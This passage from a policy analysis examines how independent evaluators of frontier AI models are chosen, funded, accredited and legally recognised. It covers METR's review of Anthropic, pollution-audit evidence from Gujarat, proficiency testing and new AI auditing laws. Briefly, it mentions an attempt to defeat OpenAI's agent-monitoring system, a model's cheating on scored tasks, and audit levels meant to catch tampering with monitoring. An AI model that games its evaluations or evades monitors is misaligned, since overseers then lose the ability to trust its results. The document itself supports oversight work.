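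The same arithmetic applies to METR's claim that the pace has about doubled. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This should make the claim somewhat more credible, because an evaluator that leans towards "no" is less likely to say "yes" by mistake. Anthropic's interests are less clear. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress, but its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down.

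McCandlish's agreement adds less than it seems to, because METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviewed Anthropic's staff. If those records are misleading, both parties are likely to make the same mistake. One source with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a 50% probability to 80%, and a second, independent source with the same ratio raises it to 94%. In the extreme case, where the two sources share all their errors, the second opinion leaves the probability at 80%.

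A "safe" verdict is also weaker evidence when the developer can block publication of other verdicts. Suppose three evaluators with the 80% and 20% rates test a model independently, and the company allows only "safe" verdicts to appear. At least one will appear 99% of the time if the model is safe, and 49% of the time if it is not. A reader who knows only that some evaluator called the model safe should use a likelihood ratio of about 2, which raises a 50% probability that the model is safe to 67%. Anthropic has this power under its first tier, though nothing suggests that it has suppressed a finding. Anthropic could remove the worry by announcing every evaluation at the start, since readers would then notice if a report never came out.

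### How anyone could learn the error rates

The 80% and 20% in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding rates for METR or any other evaluator of frontier models. To measure them, someone would need a record of past verdicts and would need to know which were right.

It takes many releases to learn from outcomes whether an evaluator's "low risk" verdicts are reliable. If an evaluator wrongly clears a model that has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there will still be no catastrophe 95% of the time. One uneventful release therefore raises the odds that the evaluator was right by a factor of only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but the evaluation is meant to prevent one.

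An evaluator's reliability is also hard to estimate from a small number of models. Suppose 10 models eventually proved safe and 10 unsafe, and an evaluator had said "safe" about 8 of the safe ones and 2 of the unsafe ones. The observed rates would be 80% and 20%, but the 95% intervals would run from about 44% to 97% for the safe models and from about 3% to 56% for the unsafe ones. At the favourable ends of both ranges, the likelihood ratio is nearly 40. At the unfavourable ends it is below 1, so a "safe" verdict would be weak evidence that a model was unsafe.

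METR's record gives readers some indirect evidence. Its *Updates* page lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports going back to October 2025. In May, METR (2026) found that the R&D section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. This makes it unlikely that METR would call anything safe regardless of the evidence, but it doesn't show how often METR's criticisms or endorsements are correct.

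Readers would learn more if another evaluator saw the same unredacted material. If the two evaluators disagreed, at least one would be wrong, and readers would have reason to trust both less. If they agreed, readers could be more confident that the conclusion doesn't depend on how one team thinks, although both teams could still have missed the same thing. METR could provide a little of this information now by publishing each team member's estimate. Estimates ranging from 1.9 to 2.1 would justify more confidence than estimates ranging from 1.2 to 3, and publishing them would probably reveal little that a competitor could use.

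Some of METR's claims will also become easier to check with time. When Anthropic releases a model, outsiders can run the benchmarks and see whether the scores fit the faster trend. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks. That analysis may contain more detail, but it will come from the company being assessed. Trade secrets lose value as competitors catch up, so Anthropic could agree to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed period, say two years. That would be too late for readers to act on the verdict, but they could check whether METR had read the evidence well and decide how much to trust its next verdict. Without such a commitment, part of the record may never become public. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, one of the models the estimate depends on.

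## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

When readers have to take METR's word about evidence that Anthropic removed, it matters what METR would lose by displeasing Anthropic. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would not lose a fee. But an evaluator can depend on a developer for free use of its models and for future invitations, and its staff can have friendships and careers tied to the developer. Any of these can bias a result even if everyone involved is honest.

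### Fees, access, invitations and friends

Commercial evaluators charge fees. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, who will test Anthropic's safeguards. A fee can affect how an evaluator settles doubtful cases. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 12 of 200 trials, but in five of the 12 the instructions were arguably unclear. An evaluator who counts all 12 reports a rate of 6%, and one who excludes the five reports 3.5%. Either choice is defensible, but an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to favour the lower figure. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) warns that evaluators who need steady demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments.

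Free access to models is valuable too, and donors can't replace access to an unreleased model the way they can replace a lost fee. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, wrote that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Developers give METR free access for evaluations, and several also give it free access for its other research. METR could therefore lose unrelated projects if it quarrelled with a developer over one report. An evaluator in this position may spend its time on questions the developer doesn't mind, without altering any results.

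The hope of future invitations can influence even an evaluator that pays for its own computing. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report and an account of an attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. All three depended on the companies' cooperation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked on behalf of an auditor with an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" An evaluator that hopes to return may soften a summary or delay publishing until the developer has fixed the problem.

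Invitations can also bias the whole field without changing any evaluator's behaviour. Suppose ten evaluators differ in strictness and developers mostly invite back the lenient ones. After a few years, only the lenient evaluators will have long records and inside experience. Readers who judge evaluators by experience will then trust the lenient ones, though none of them ever changed a result to please a developer. METR is a counterexample, since it criticised Anthropic's February risk report and still got the closest access of any evaluator in October, but a less famous critic might not have been given that access.

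Personal and career ties affect whom an evaluator believes. Someone who used to work with a company's safety team may accept its explanations more readily than a stranger would. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that evaluators who come from AI companies may still own shares that they usually can't sell for some time, and that evaluators may later take jobs at companies they assessed.

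Evaluators also get information through these ties. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, outside evaluators have lost a source of information about OpenAI that formal access can't easily replace.

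### What shopping around does to a verdict

A developer that chooses its evaluators can consult several and publish only the report it likes. Suppose, as in the invented example above, that each evaluator gives a favourable report 80% of the time for a safe model and 20% of the time for an unsafe one. The chance that at least one of *n* evaluators gives a favourable report is then 1 − 0.2ⁿ for a safe model and 1 − 0.8ⁿ for an unsafe one. Both chances approach 1 as *n* grows, so a published favourable report becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe.

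| Evaluators consulted | Favourable report if safe | Favourable report if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief in safety rises to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

These figures assume that the evaluators err independently, which is unlikely if they use the same tasks or rely on the same company records. If they shared all their errors, they would always agree, so consulting more of them would not help the developer and the ratio would stay at 4. Variety among evaluators therefore makes shopping around more effective, but it also makes full publication more informative. Three independent "safe" verdicts, all published, have a combined ratio of 64 and would raise a 50% belief to 98%. If two of the three published verdicts were "unsafe",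 the same belief would fall to 20%.

A developer that knows which evaluator is lenient can get much the same effect without hiding any results. An evaluator that calls 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones safe has a ratio of 1.9, slightly worse than the best of three ordinary evaluators. Before 2008, banks could both hide unfavourable credit ratings and choose lenient agencies. Kalkar and colleagues write that a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another that would give it.

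### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest experiment on auditors' incentives studied factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

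Under the old system, the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The rules were nonetheless strict on paper. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

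The researchers moved about half the plants, chosen at random, to a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks (back-checks).
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

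To compare the two systems, the researchers also had the colleges back-check some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within its legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that the old system was especially inaccurate for some pollutants. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

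Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. Those plants faced the largest penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator reserved its harshest punishments for the worst polluters.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

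Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. Higher fees alone probably would not have been enough, because doing the work properly cost the average auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees more per audit and the new system paid only 21,000 more. Many auditors would have earned more by taking the higher fee and still skipping the measurements.

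### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors had the required qualifications and still misreported, so showing that AI evaluators are competent won't rule out misreporting if developers choose and pay them. The amount of misreporting is unlikely to be the same in AI evaluation. Many of the auditors seem to have reported readings they never took, and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

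Back-checks would work for some AI results. A second laboratory can rerun a benchmark if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. But nobody could back-check METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, because no instrument can measure the true figure. A second team could only look at the evidence and make its own judgement.

Back-checks also deter less when an evaluator produces few results. If each reading has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator who skews two reports in a year has only a 36% chance. To deter as well, a back-check scheme for AI evaluations would need to repeat a much larger share of the work, which would be expensive.

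Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to take part than the researchers could use. AI has a few dozen evaluators worldwide, with different specialities, so only two or three might be qualified to test for covert misbehaviour.

The plants also had to let the auditor in, because the state could close any plant that didn't file an audit, or cut off its water and electricity. But an AI developer that takes part voluntarily can turn away an evaluator it doesn't like. The emissions result also depended on the state, because honest reports gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up only if the regulator would act on those reports.

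### Is refusing fees enough?

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid depending on developers for money. In 2024 a philanthropic collaboration awarded it about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million in six months, about five times its contributions for all of 2024, which CNBC put at $13.6 million based on METR's tax filing. METR lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It no longer accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies. Barnes had earlier been open to such donations if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of METR's funding.

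This protects METR from losing fees, but not from losing access or invitations. It also doesn't address the social ties METR has disclosed. Gyges cites those ties in arguing that METR would fail a financial auditor's test of independence. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnes worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

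METR's answer used to be that it was not an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR as saying that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything, and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was a set of informal pilots. That answer is less convincing now that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Clubic reports that Anthropic requires these evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its hardware, does not seem to strictly meet the operational condition. But METR as an organisation could carry on if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

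Disclosing social ties is useful, but readers can't tell from the disclosure how large any bias is, or even its direction. An evaluator with friends at a company may trust its staff too much, but may also hear worries from those friends that the company would never put in a report.

The main reply to Gyges is that few people can do this work. Thurnherr and colleagues note that much of the expertise and data needed to develop evaluations is in the private sector. An evaluator who had never worked near a leading laboratory might not notice when a broken tool caused a model to fail a test, or know which internal records to ask for. METR also has to compete for these people. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limits its recruiting because AI companies offer such high pay.

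This is a good argument for employing people who have worked at AI companies, but a weaker one for letting them assess their former teams, keep their shares or move straight to a job at a company they have just assessed. Rules against those things would leave most of the expertise available, though in an embedded team of six, even one or two people stepping aside would be a serious loss.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, written from within the AI safety community, argues that the problem goes beyond individual conflicts of interest and that evaluators have ended up helping the companies. One commenter replies that even if this is true, having evaluators already in place makes it easier for lawmakers to require evaluations later. That defence is reasonable only if the law also changes who selects the evaluator, because otherwise it will require evaluations with the same conflicts of interest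 as today's.

### Who can withdraw the money

When Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture, it said that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources. Pooled and government funding differ most in who could stop paying an evaluator after an unwelcome report.

| Funding | Who selects the evaluator | Who can withdraw the money |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer |
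| Philanthropy | The developer, by granting access | Donors |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Each contributing company, for its share |
| Levy required by law | A fund administrator | The legislature |
| Public evaluator | The government | The government or legislature |

A developer can't punish a philanthropically funded evaluator by cutting its budget, but donors have interests too. A donor who gives because AI might cause a catastrophe may be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones. Donors can also lose interest, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to fund the whole field.

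They propose a voluntary pooled fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10–50 million a year by their estimate. No company could then reward or punish a particular evaluator, but any of them could stop contributing. If five companies paid equal shares and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget.

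An irrevocable trust offers some protection against this. Meta set one up with an initial $130 million over six years for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Board relies entirely on Meta to top up the trust, so the company can still let the money run out.

Kalkar and colleagues prefer a *levy*. The law would require companies to pay in advance, and a separate administrator would assign the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator only for a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification. They model the levy partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and is funded by fees those companies must pay by law. The board is a precedent for collecting the money but not for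 assigning the evaluators, because the fees fund the board itself, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. The FDA does the review itself, so companies can't choose their reviewer. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to pay for an outside review, but sometimes the firm appoints the reviewer.

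Under the levy Kalkar and colleagues propose, evaluators would earn their pay by following an approved plan, and would get no extra money for finding more failures. This removes a reason to exaggerate, but unlike Gujarat's second-year bonus, it doesn't reward accuracy. But the proposal includes a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. An administrator could use those repeats as back-checks and consider the results when assigning later work.

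A *public evaluator* doesn't need a developer's money, and it can use classified information. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that this approach is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators develop. It also makes the evaluator dependent on a government that may want its AI industry to grow, and that can silence the evaluator without cutting its budget. Mowshowitz wrote in one line of *AI #172*, an issue of his newsletter, that the US government had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. If that was accurate, the order was not a lasting ban on all publication, since CAISI's chemistry benchmark, developed with Scale AI, appeared in October.

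An evaluator with several funders is harmed less if one of them withdraws. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, whose interests often conflict, and it keeps the committees that review its research independent of both funders. An AI evaluator could similarly combine a levy with public money. It would still need a legal right to test the models, because otherwise a developer could pay its share of the levy but refuse access.

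## How accreditation tests an evaluator's competence

An evaluator with secure funding and full access to a model can still run a bad test. Older fields guard against this by having an outside body inspect laboratories. A builder who orders a strength test on concrete doesn't have to judge the laboratory's staff and machines, because an accreditor has inspected them and will inspect them again.

### The chain behind an ordinary laboratory

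Accreditors assess testing laboratories against a written standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. According to *ISO/IEC 17025*, a summary by the American accreditor ANAB, the standard applies to laboratories with any number of staff, so a small AI evaluator could in principle use it.

Accreditors check one another against their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. TheBigRedGuide, a trade site, describes a week of this peer evaluation at UKAS, the United Kingdom's sole national accreditation body. UKAS has to pass to stay in the international agreements under which countries accept each other's accreditations. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* explains that a single international authority took over from two older bodies on 1 January 2026.

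A laboratory applies for a *scope*, for example measuring lead in drinking water by a named method. Under the process in UKAS's *Gain accreditation*, the laboratory must correct any serious faults the assessors find, after which an independent decision-maker within UKAS rules on the application. UKAS then publishes the scope, makes a surveillance visit after six months, checks the laboratory every year and reassesses it fully every fourth year.

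UKAS can also suspend an accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it. According to UKAS's *Sanctions*, a suspended organisation should usually regain its accreditation within three months, or within nine in exceptional cases. Customers can look up who has lost accreditation in UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026), which UKAS updates weekly. On 26 October, it listed a British firm that had lost its testing accreditation on 6 October. An AI evaluator that does poor work may lose its reputation, but nobody keeps a comparable list of AI evaluators.

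A UKAS accreditation certificate attests to "technical competence for a defined scope" and a working quality management system, as long as the holder continues to meet the requirements. It doesn't certify that the tested product is safe, since an accredited laboratory may correctly report that a town's water is poisonous. It also doesn't guarantee that every result is true, because competent people make mistakes and assessors see only some of the work.

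An accreditor might approve an AI evaluator for "measuring how often language-model agents complete capture-the-flag tasks". Its assessors could check that staff keep practice tasks apart from test tasks, record the harness and model version, and verify the scoring code. The accreditation would not cover the evaluator's work on biological weapons or covert misbehaviour. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that official designation to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms shouldn't extend to assessing cyber capabilities.

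### Proficiency tests and the z-score

Assessors learn from records and visits, but the most direct check is whether the laboratory gets the right answer. In a proficiency test, an organiser has several laboratories measure the same or similar items and judges each result against criteria set beforehand. A draft UKAS policy (2026) requires accredited laboratories to take part wherever a suitable scheme exists. Outside comparison can reveal systematic errors that a laboratory's internal checks miss. For example, reweighing a sample on a balance that always reads 2% high will not reveal the error.

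A laboratory that does badly in proficiency testing can still gain accreditation if it shows that it has removed the cause. If no suitable scheme exists, it can rely on other evidence, such as repeated tests or reference materials, which are samples with known properties. An accreditor could therefore start work on AI evaluators before a proficiency scheme exists for them.

Organisers commonly convert each result into a *z-score*:

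*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value (the organiser's best estimate of the right answer) and *σ* is the standard deviation the organiser allows. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and anything further out is unsatisfactory, as is a score of exactly 3 or −3. If a competent laboratory's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, its scores will fall outside ±2 about one time in 20 and outside ±3 about one time in 370.

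Suppose that five AI evaluators run the same 100 tasks on the same model. The organiser has no independent way of knowing the right answer, so it takes the median result, 60%, as the assigned value, and allows a deviation of 4 points. One evaluator reports 71%. Its score is (71 − 60) / 4 = 2.75, so it receives a warning.

| Evaluator | Pass rate | *z* if the assigned value is 60% | *z* if the assigned value is 71% |
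|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | −0.75 | −3.5 |
| B | 59% | −0.25 | −3.0 |
| C | 60% | 0 | −2.75 |
| D | 62% | 0.5 | −2.25 |
| E | 71% | 2.75 | 0 |

Chance is unlikely to explain E's result. All five used the same tasks, so only the model's variation from run to run matters. If the model always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 40 half the time, its score will average 60% with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. It would reach 71% by luck less than one time in a thousand, so E must have done something differently.

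E may have been better at elicitation. A chemist measuring lead in a water sample can err in either direction, but in a capability test, clumsy prompts or a tight token limit can only hide what the model can do. Good prompts can't make it solve tasks that are beyond it. So if E's successes are genuine, 71% is the best available estimate and the other four evaluators have underestimated the model. If the organiser accepts this estimate, E's score becomes perfect, C and D get warnings, and A and B fail, as the last column of the table shows.

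Such gaps can be large. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. If 62.7% were the assigned value, with the same 4-point allowance, the 99.9% result would have a *z*-score of 9.3, although neither result was a mistake.

Consensus is therefore a poor reference value for a capability test. Using it can also encourage evaluators to weaken their tests. UKAS expects laboratories to investigate flagged results and take corrective action. An evaluator anxious to keep its accreditation could lower a score of 71% towards the consensus by dropping the prompts that had worked. If every evaluator did this, their scores would agree closely, but all of them would underestimate the model's capability.

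But the highest score could also be wrong. E's harness might have leaked the answers, or its scoring code might have counted as success the kind of cheating METR caught in GPT-5.6 Sol. An organiser would have to read the logs of the tasks that only E's runs solved, then give E's set-up to the other evaluators. If they also reached about 71% by permitted means, the organiser should raise the assigned value.

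### Tests that would work for AI evaluators

An organiser can avoid the elicitation problem by giving every evaluator the same model version, harness, prompts and token limit, with enough repeated runs to average out chance. Consensus is then a reasonable reference, because a result far from the others probably comes from an error in running or scoring the test. A result close to the consensus would show that the evaluator can follow a procedure, but not that it can find a model's hidden skills.

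The organiser could also test judgement without running a model. It could send every evaluator the same 200 transcripts, ask which ones show a forbidden action, and mark the answers against a key that experts had agreed in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a related measure of audit quality, whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement alone would not be enough, since auditors with the same training may make the same mistakes, but the marking key would expose some of those.

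Testing elicitation requires a model whose ability the organiser already knows. An organiser could train a model to solve 80 of 100 tasks, but only when an evaluator prompts it in a certain way or trains it further. An evaluator that reported only 40 would have missed half of the tasks the model could solve. Although a planted skill may be easier or harder to elicit than one learned in ordinary training, the assigned value would no longer depend on what most evaluators found.

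Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests for individual evaluators, modelled on those in forensic science. Where possible, they want organisers to include the tests in routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. They write that standards and institutions for this kind of testing do not exist yet.

### Evidence from medical and forensic laboratories

Results from drug testing suggest that disguising a test greatly affects its outcome. In 1985 the US Centers for Disease Control published a study of 13 laboratories that tested urine samples for methadone clinics. The clinics sent in prepared samples as though they came from patients. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 11% to 94% on samples that contained barbiturates and from 0% to 33% on samples that contained methadone. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew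 to be tests than with routine ones.

The study is old, small and confined to one kind of laboratory, so its error rates don't apply to AI evaluation. The difference in care between known tests and ordinary work is more likely to apply. An AI evaluator that knew it was taking a proficiency test could assign its best engineer and run every task ten times, then use a junior team and run each task once for paying clients.

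Commercial incentives can also weaken the tests. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported that the head of the leading American provider of forensic proficiency tests had said that "easy tests are favored by the community". Laboratories buy these tests, so a provider that sets hard ones may lose customers, just as a strict evaluator may lose clients.

Many of the pollution auditors in Gujarat misreported despite their degrees and certification, which is a reason not to rely on credentials. Several changes together made the auditors more truthful. One was the introduction of unannounced back-checks, which resembled disguised proficiency tests on real work.

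None of these results isolates the effect of accreditation. The Gujarat study had no comparison group of uncertified auditors, who might have been even worse. The drug-testing study compared laboratories' results on samples they knew were tests with their results on samples they thought were routine. It did not compare accredited laboratories with unaccredited ones. Rising scores in an open proficiency scheme wouldn't show that accreditation improves competence either, because scores can rise when weak laboratories drop out or organisers send easier samples. A convincing study would send disguised samples to comparable laboratories before and after only some of them, ideally chosen at random, went through accreditation.

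Even so, the evidence favours an accreditor that repeats some real evaluations without warning over one that checks only qualifications and paperwork.

### Singapore's programme for AI testers

On 18 May 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI systems, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation runs the scheme. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes the foundation as a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The scheme follows a trial programme that had tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors since February 2025.

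The scheme is for firms that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, such as testing a hospital's chatbot. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists what an applicant must show:

- technical competence in the specific tests it offers, which the foundation checks against guidelines such as the government's starter kit for testing applications built on language models
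- a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore
- sound finances
- the staff and capacity to do the work
- a declared scope that matches what it can really do

Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply again. The foundation attests only that the firm has shown competence for a documented scope, not that the systems it tests are safe. The assessment does not cover later changes to a system, emergent risks, or risks that arise from connecting it to other companies' software. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

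Annual renewal makes sense because a year-old method may already be obsolete in this field. But the published criteria don't mention impartiality, which ISO/IEC 17025 treats as a basic requirement alongside competence. They also don't mention proficiency tests. The foundation was still refining the criteria with industry, so it may add either. It also offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers, which should help a new market grow but gives the foundation an interest in having plenty of firms to recommend.

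The foundation had planned to open the scheme in the third quarter of 2026. As of 30 August, its description of the scheme still listed that quarter for the expected opening, invited expressions of interest and named no accredited firms.

A few other schemes cover parts of the field. In August 2026 CREST, which accredits cybersecurity firms, launched an accreditation for providers that test the security of systems built on generative AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The ordinary accreditation chain also extends to AI management systems. BSI (2025) announced that UKAS had accredited it to certify companies against a standard for these systems, ISO/IEC 42001. A BSI certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures for managing AI, but reveals little about what its models can do.

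These schemes slightly qualify the claim by Kalkar and colleagues that no criteria or institutions exist for accrediting AI evaluators. Firms that test the security of AI products can now apply for accreditation, but an organisation such as METR, which judges how dangerous a leading developer's newest models are, has nowhere obvious to apply.

### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues outlined a possible system for those organisations, with four AI Assurance Levels that describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion. These levels are unrelated to the AL1–AL3 access levels described earlier. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so the level isn't a grade for the company.

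| Level | Duration | What an audit can detect | What it can miss | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | One evaluator or a small team |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited evaluators, with stronger independence rules |
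| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several accredited auditors, whom an oversight body can inspect |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; compromised hardware | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement |

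At AAL-1, auditors test the model by sending it requests and accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they see internal records, interview staff across the company and rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations. At AAL-3, they can also see all of the models' internals and have the right to examine anything. At AAL-4, they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them, as a country might under an arms control treaty.

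Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper two levels aren't yet feasible and would cost several million dollars a year by the same estimate.

The scale would make reports easier to compare, because a finding of "no evidence of dangerous cyber skills" means much less after three weeks of requests than after months of access. Real audits won't always fit the scale. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in its use of interviews and internal data, but METR didn't use the unreleased models, so it couldn't have rerun the company's tests on them.

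Brundage and colleagues also propose that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company they audit, and that other team members disclose any stake they hold. Audit firms shouldn't depend heavily on one client's fees or mix audits with consulting. Other industries often see a risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold because it has so few leading developers. People who recently left a developer could work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit. Lead auditors might also have to sign their findings, which Brundage and colleagues say has improved results in financial auditing.

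An accreditation programme would certify people at a basic level in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their certified staff and quality management. Unaccredited people could still do limited technical work, and extra training could bring in academics. An oversight body modelled on the one for American financial auditors would set standards, inspect audits and revoke credentials. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

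Repeating an audit would be expensive, but it is the part of the plan most likely to catch a well-qualified auditor who does careless work. It also has the same problem as consensus, because the oversight body can't assume the original auditor was wrong if a second one disagrees. The body will need people who can judge the evidence themselves.

The proposal has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would be natural candidates for accreditation and might benefit from rules that suit them. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid when so few people understand the work, but the plan would limit the risk by giving people from outside both AI and auditing significant representation on the oversight body's board.

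Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to be achievable by early to mid-2026, given enough investment. But their table allows only accredited evaluators to do these audits. By November no accreditor was assessing organisations for this kind of work, so on a strict reading even the most capable auditor could not yet have done one.

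## What the law attaches to recognised evaluators

In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed four laws that give AI auditors or verifiers a legal role, before accreditors had decided which organisations are fit to judge the most advanced models. One law requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, and two affect how a court may treat an audited company.

| Law | Who confers the status | Main criteria | Must developers use one? | Legal effect of the work | How the status ends |
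|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (IVOs) | Government Operations Agency | Expertise in assessing risk, qualified staff, no dependence on the company assessed | No | An audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it | The agency suspends or terminates it |
| California AB 1405 (registry) | The same agency | Information about the auditor and its methods, and a fee | No, but only registered auditors may do covered audits from 2029 | None stated | The agency removes the auditor after notice and a chance to respond |
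| Illinois SB 315 (annual audits) | Nobody; the developer picks the auditor | Demonstrated competence and no financial interest in either direction | Yes, from 2028, for the largest developers | A published finding on whether the developer complied | There is no status to lose |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (pilot) | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | Expertise | No | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases | At the latest, when the pilot ends |

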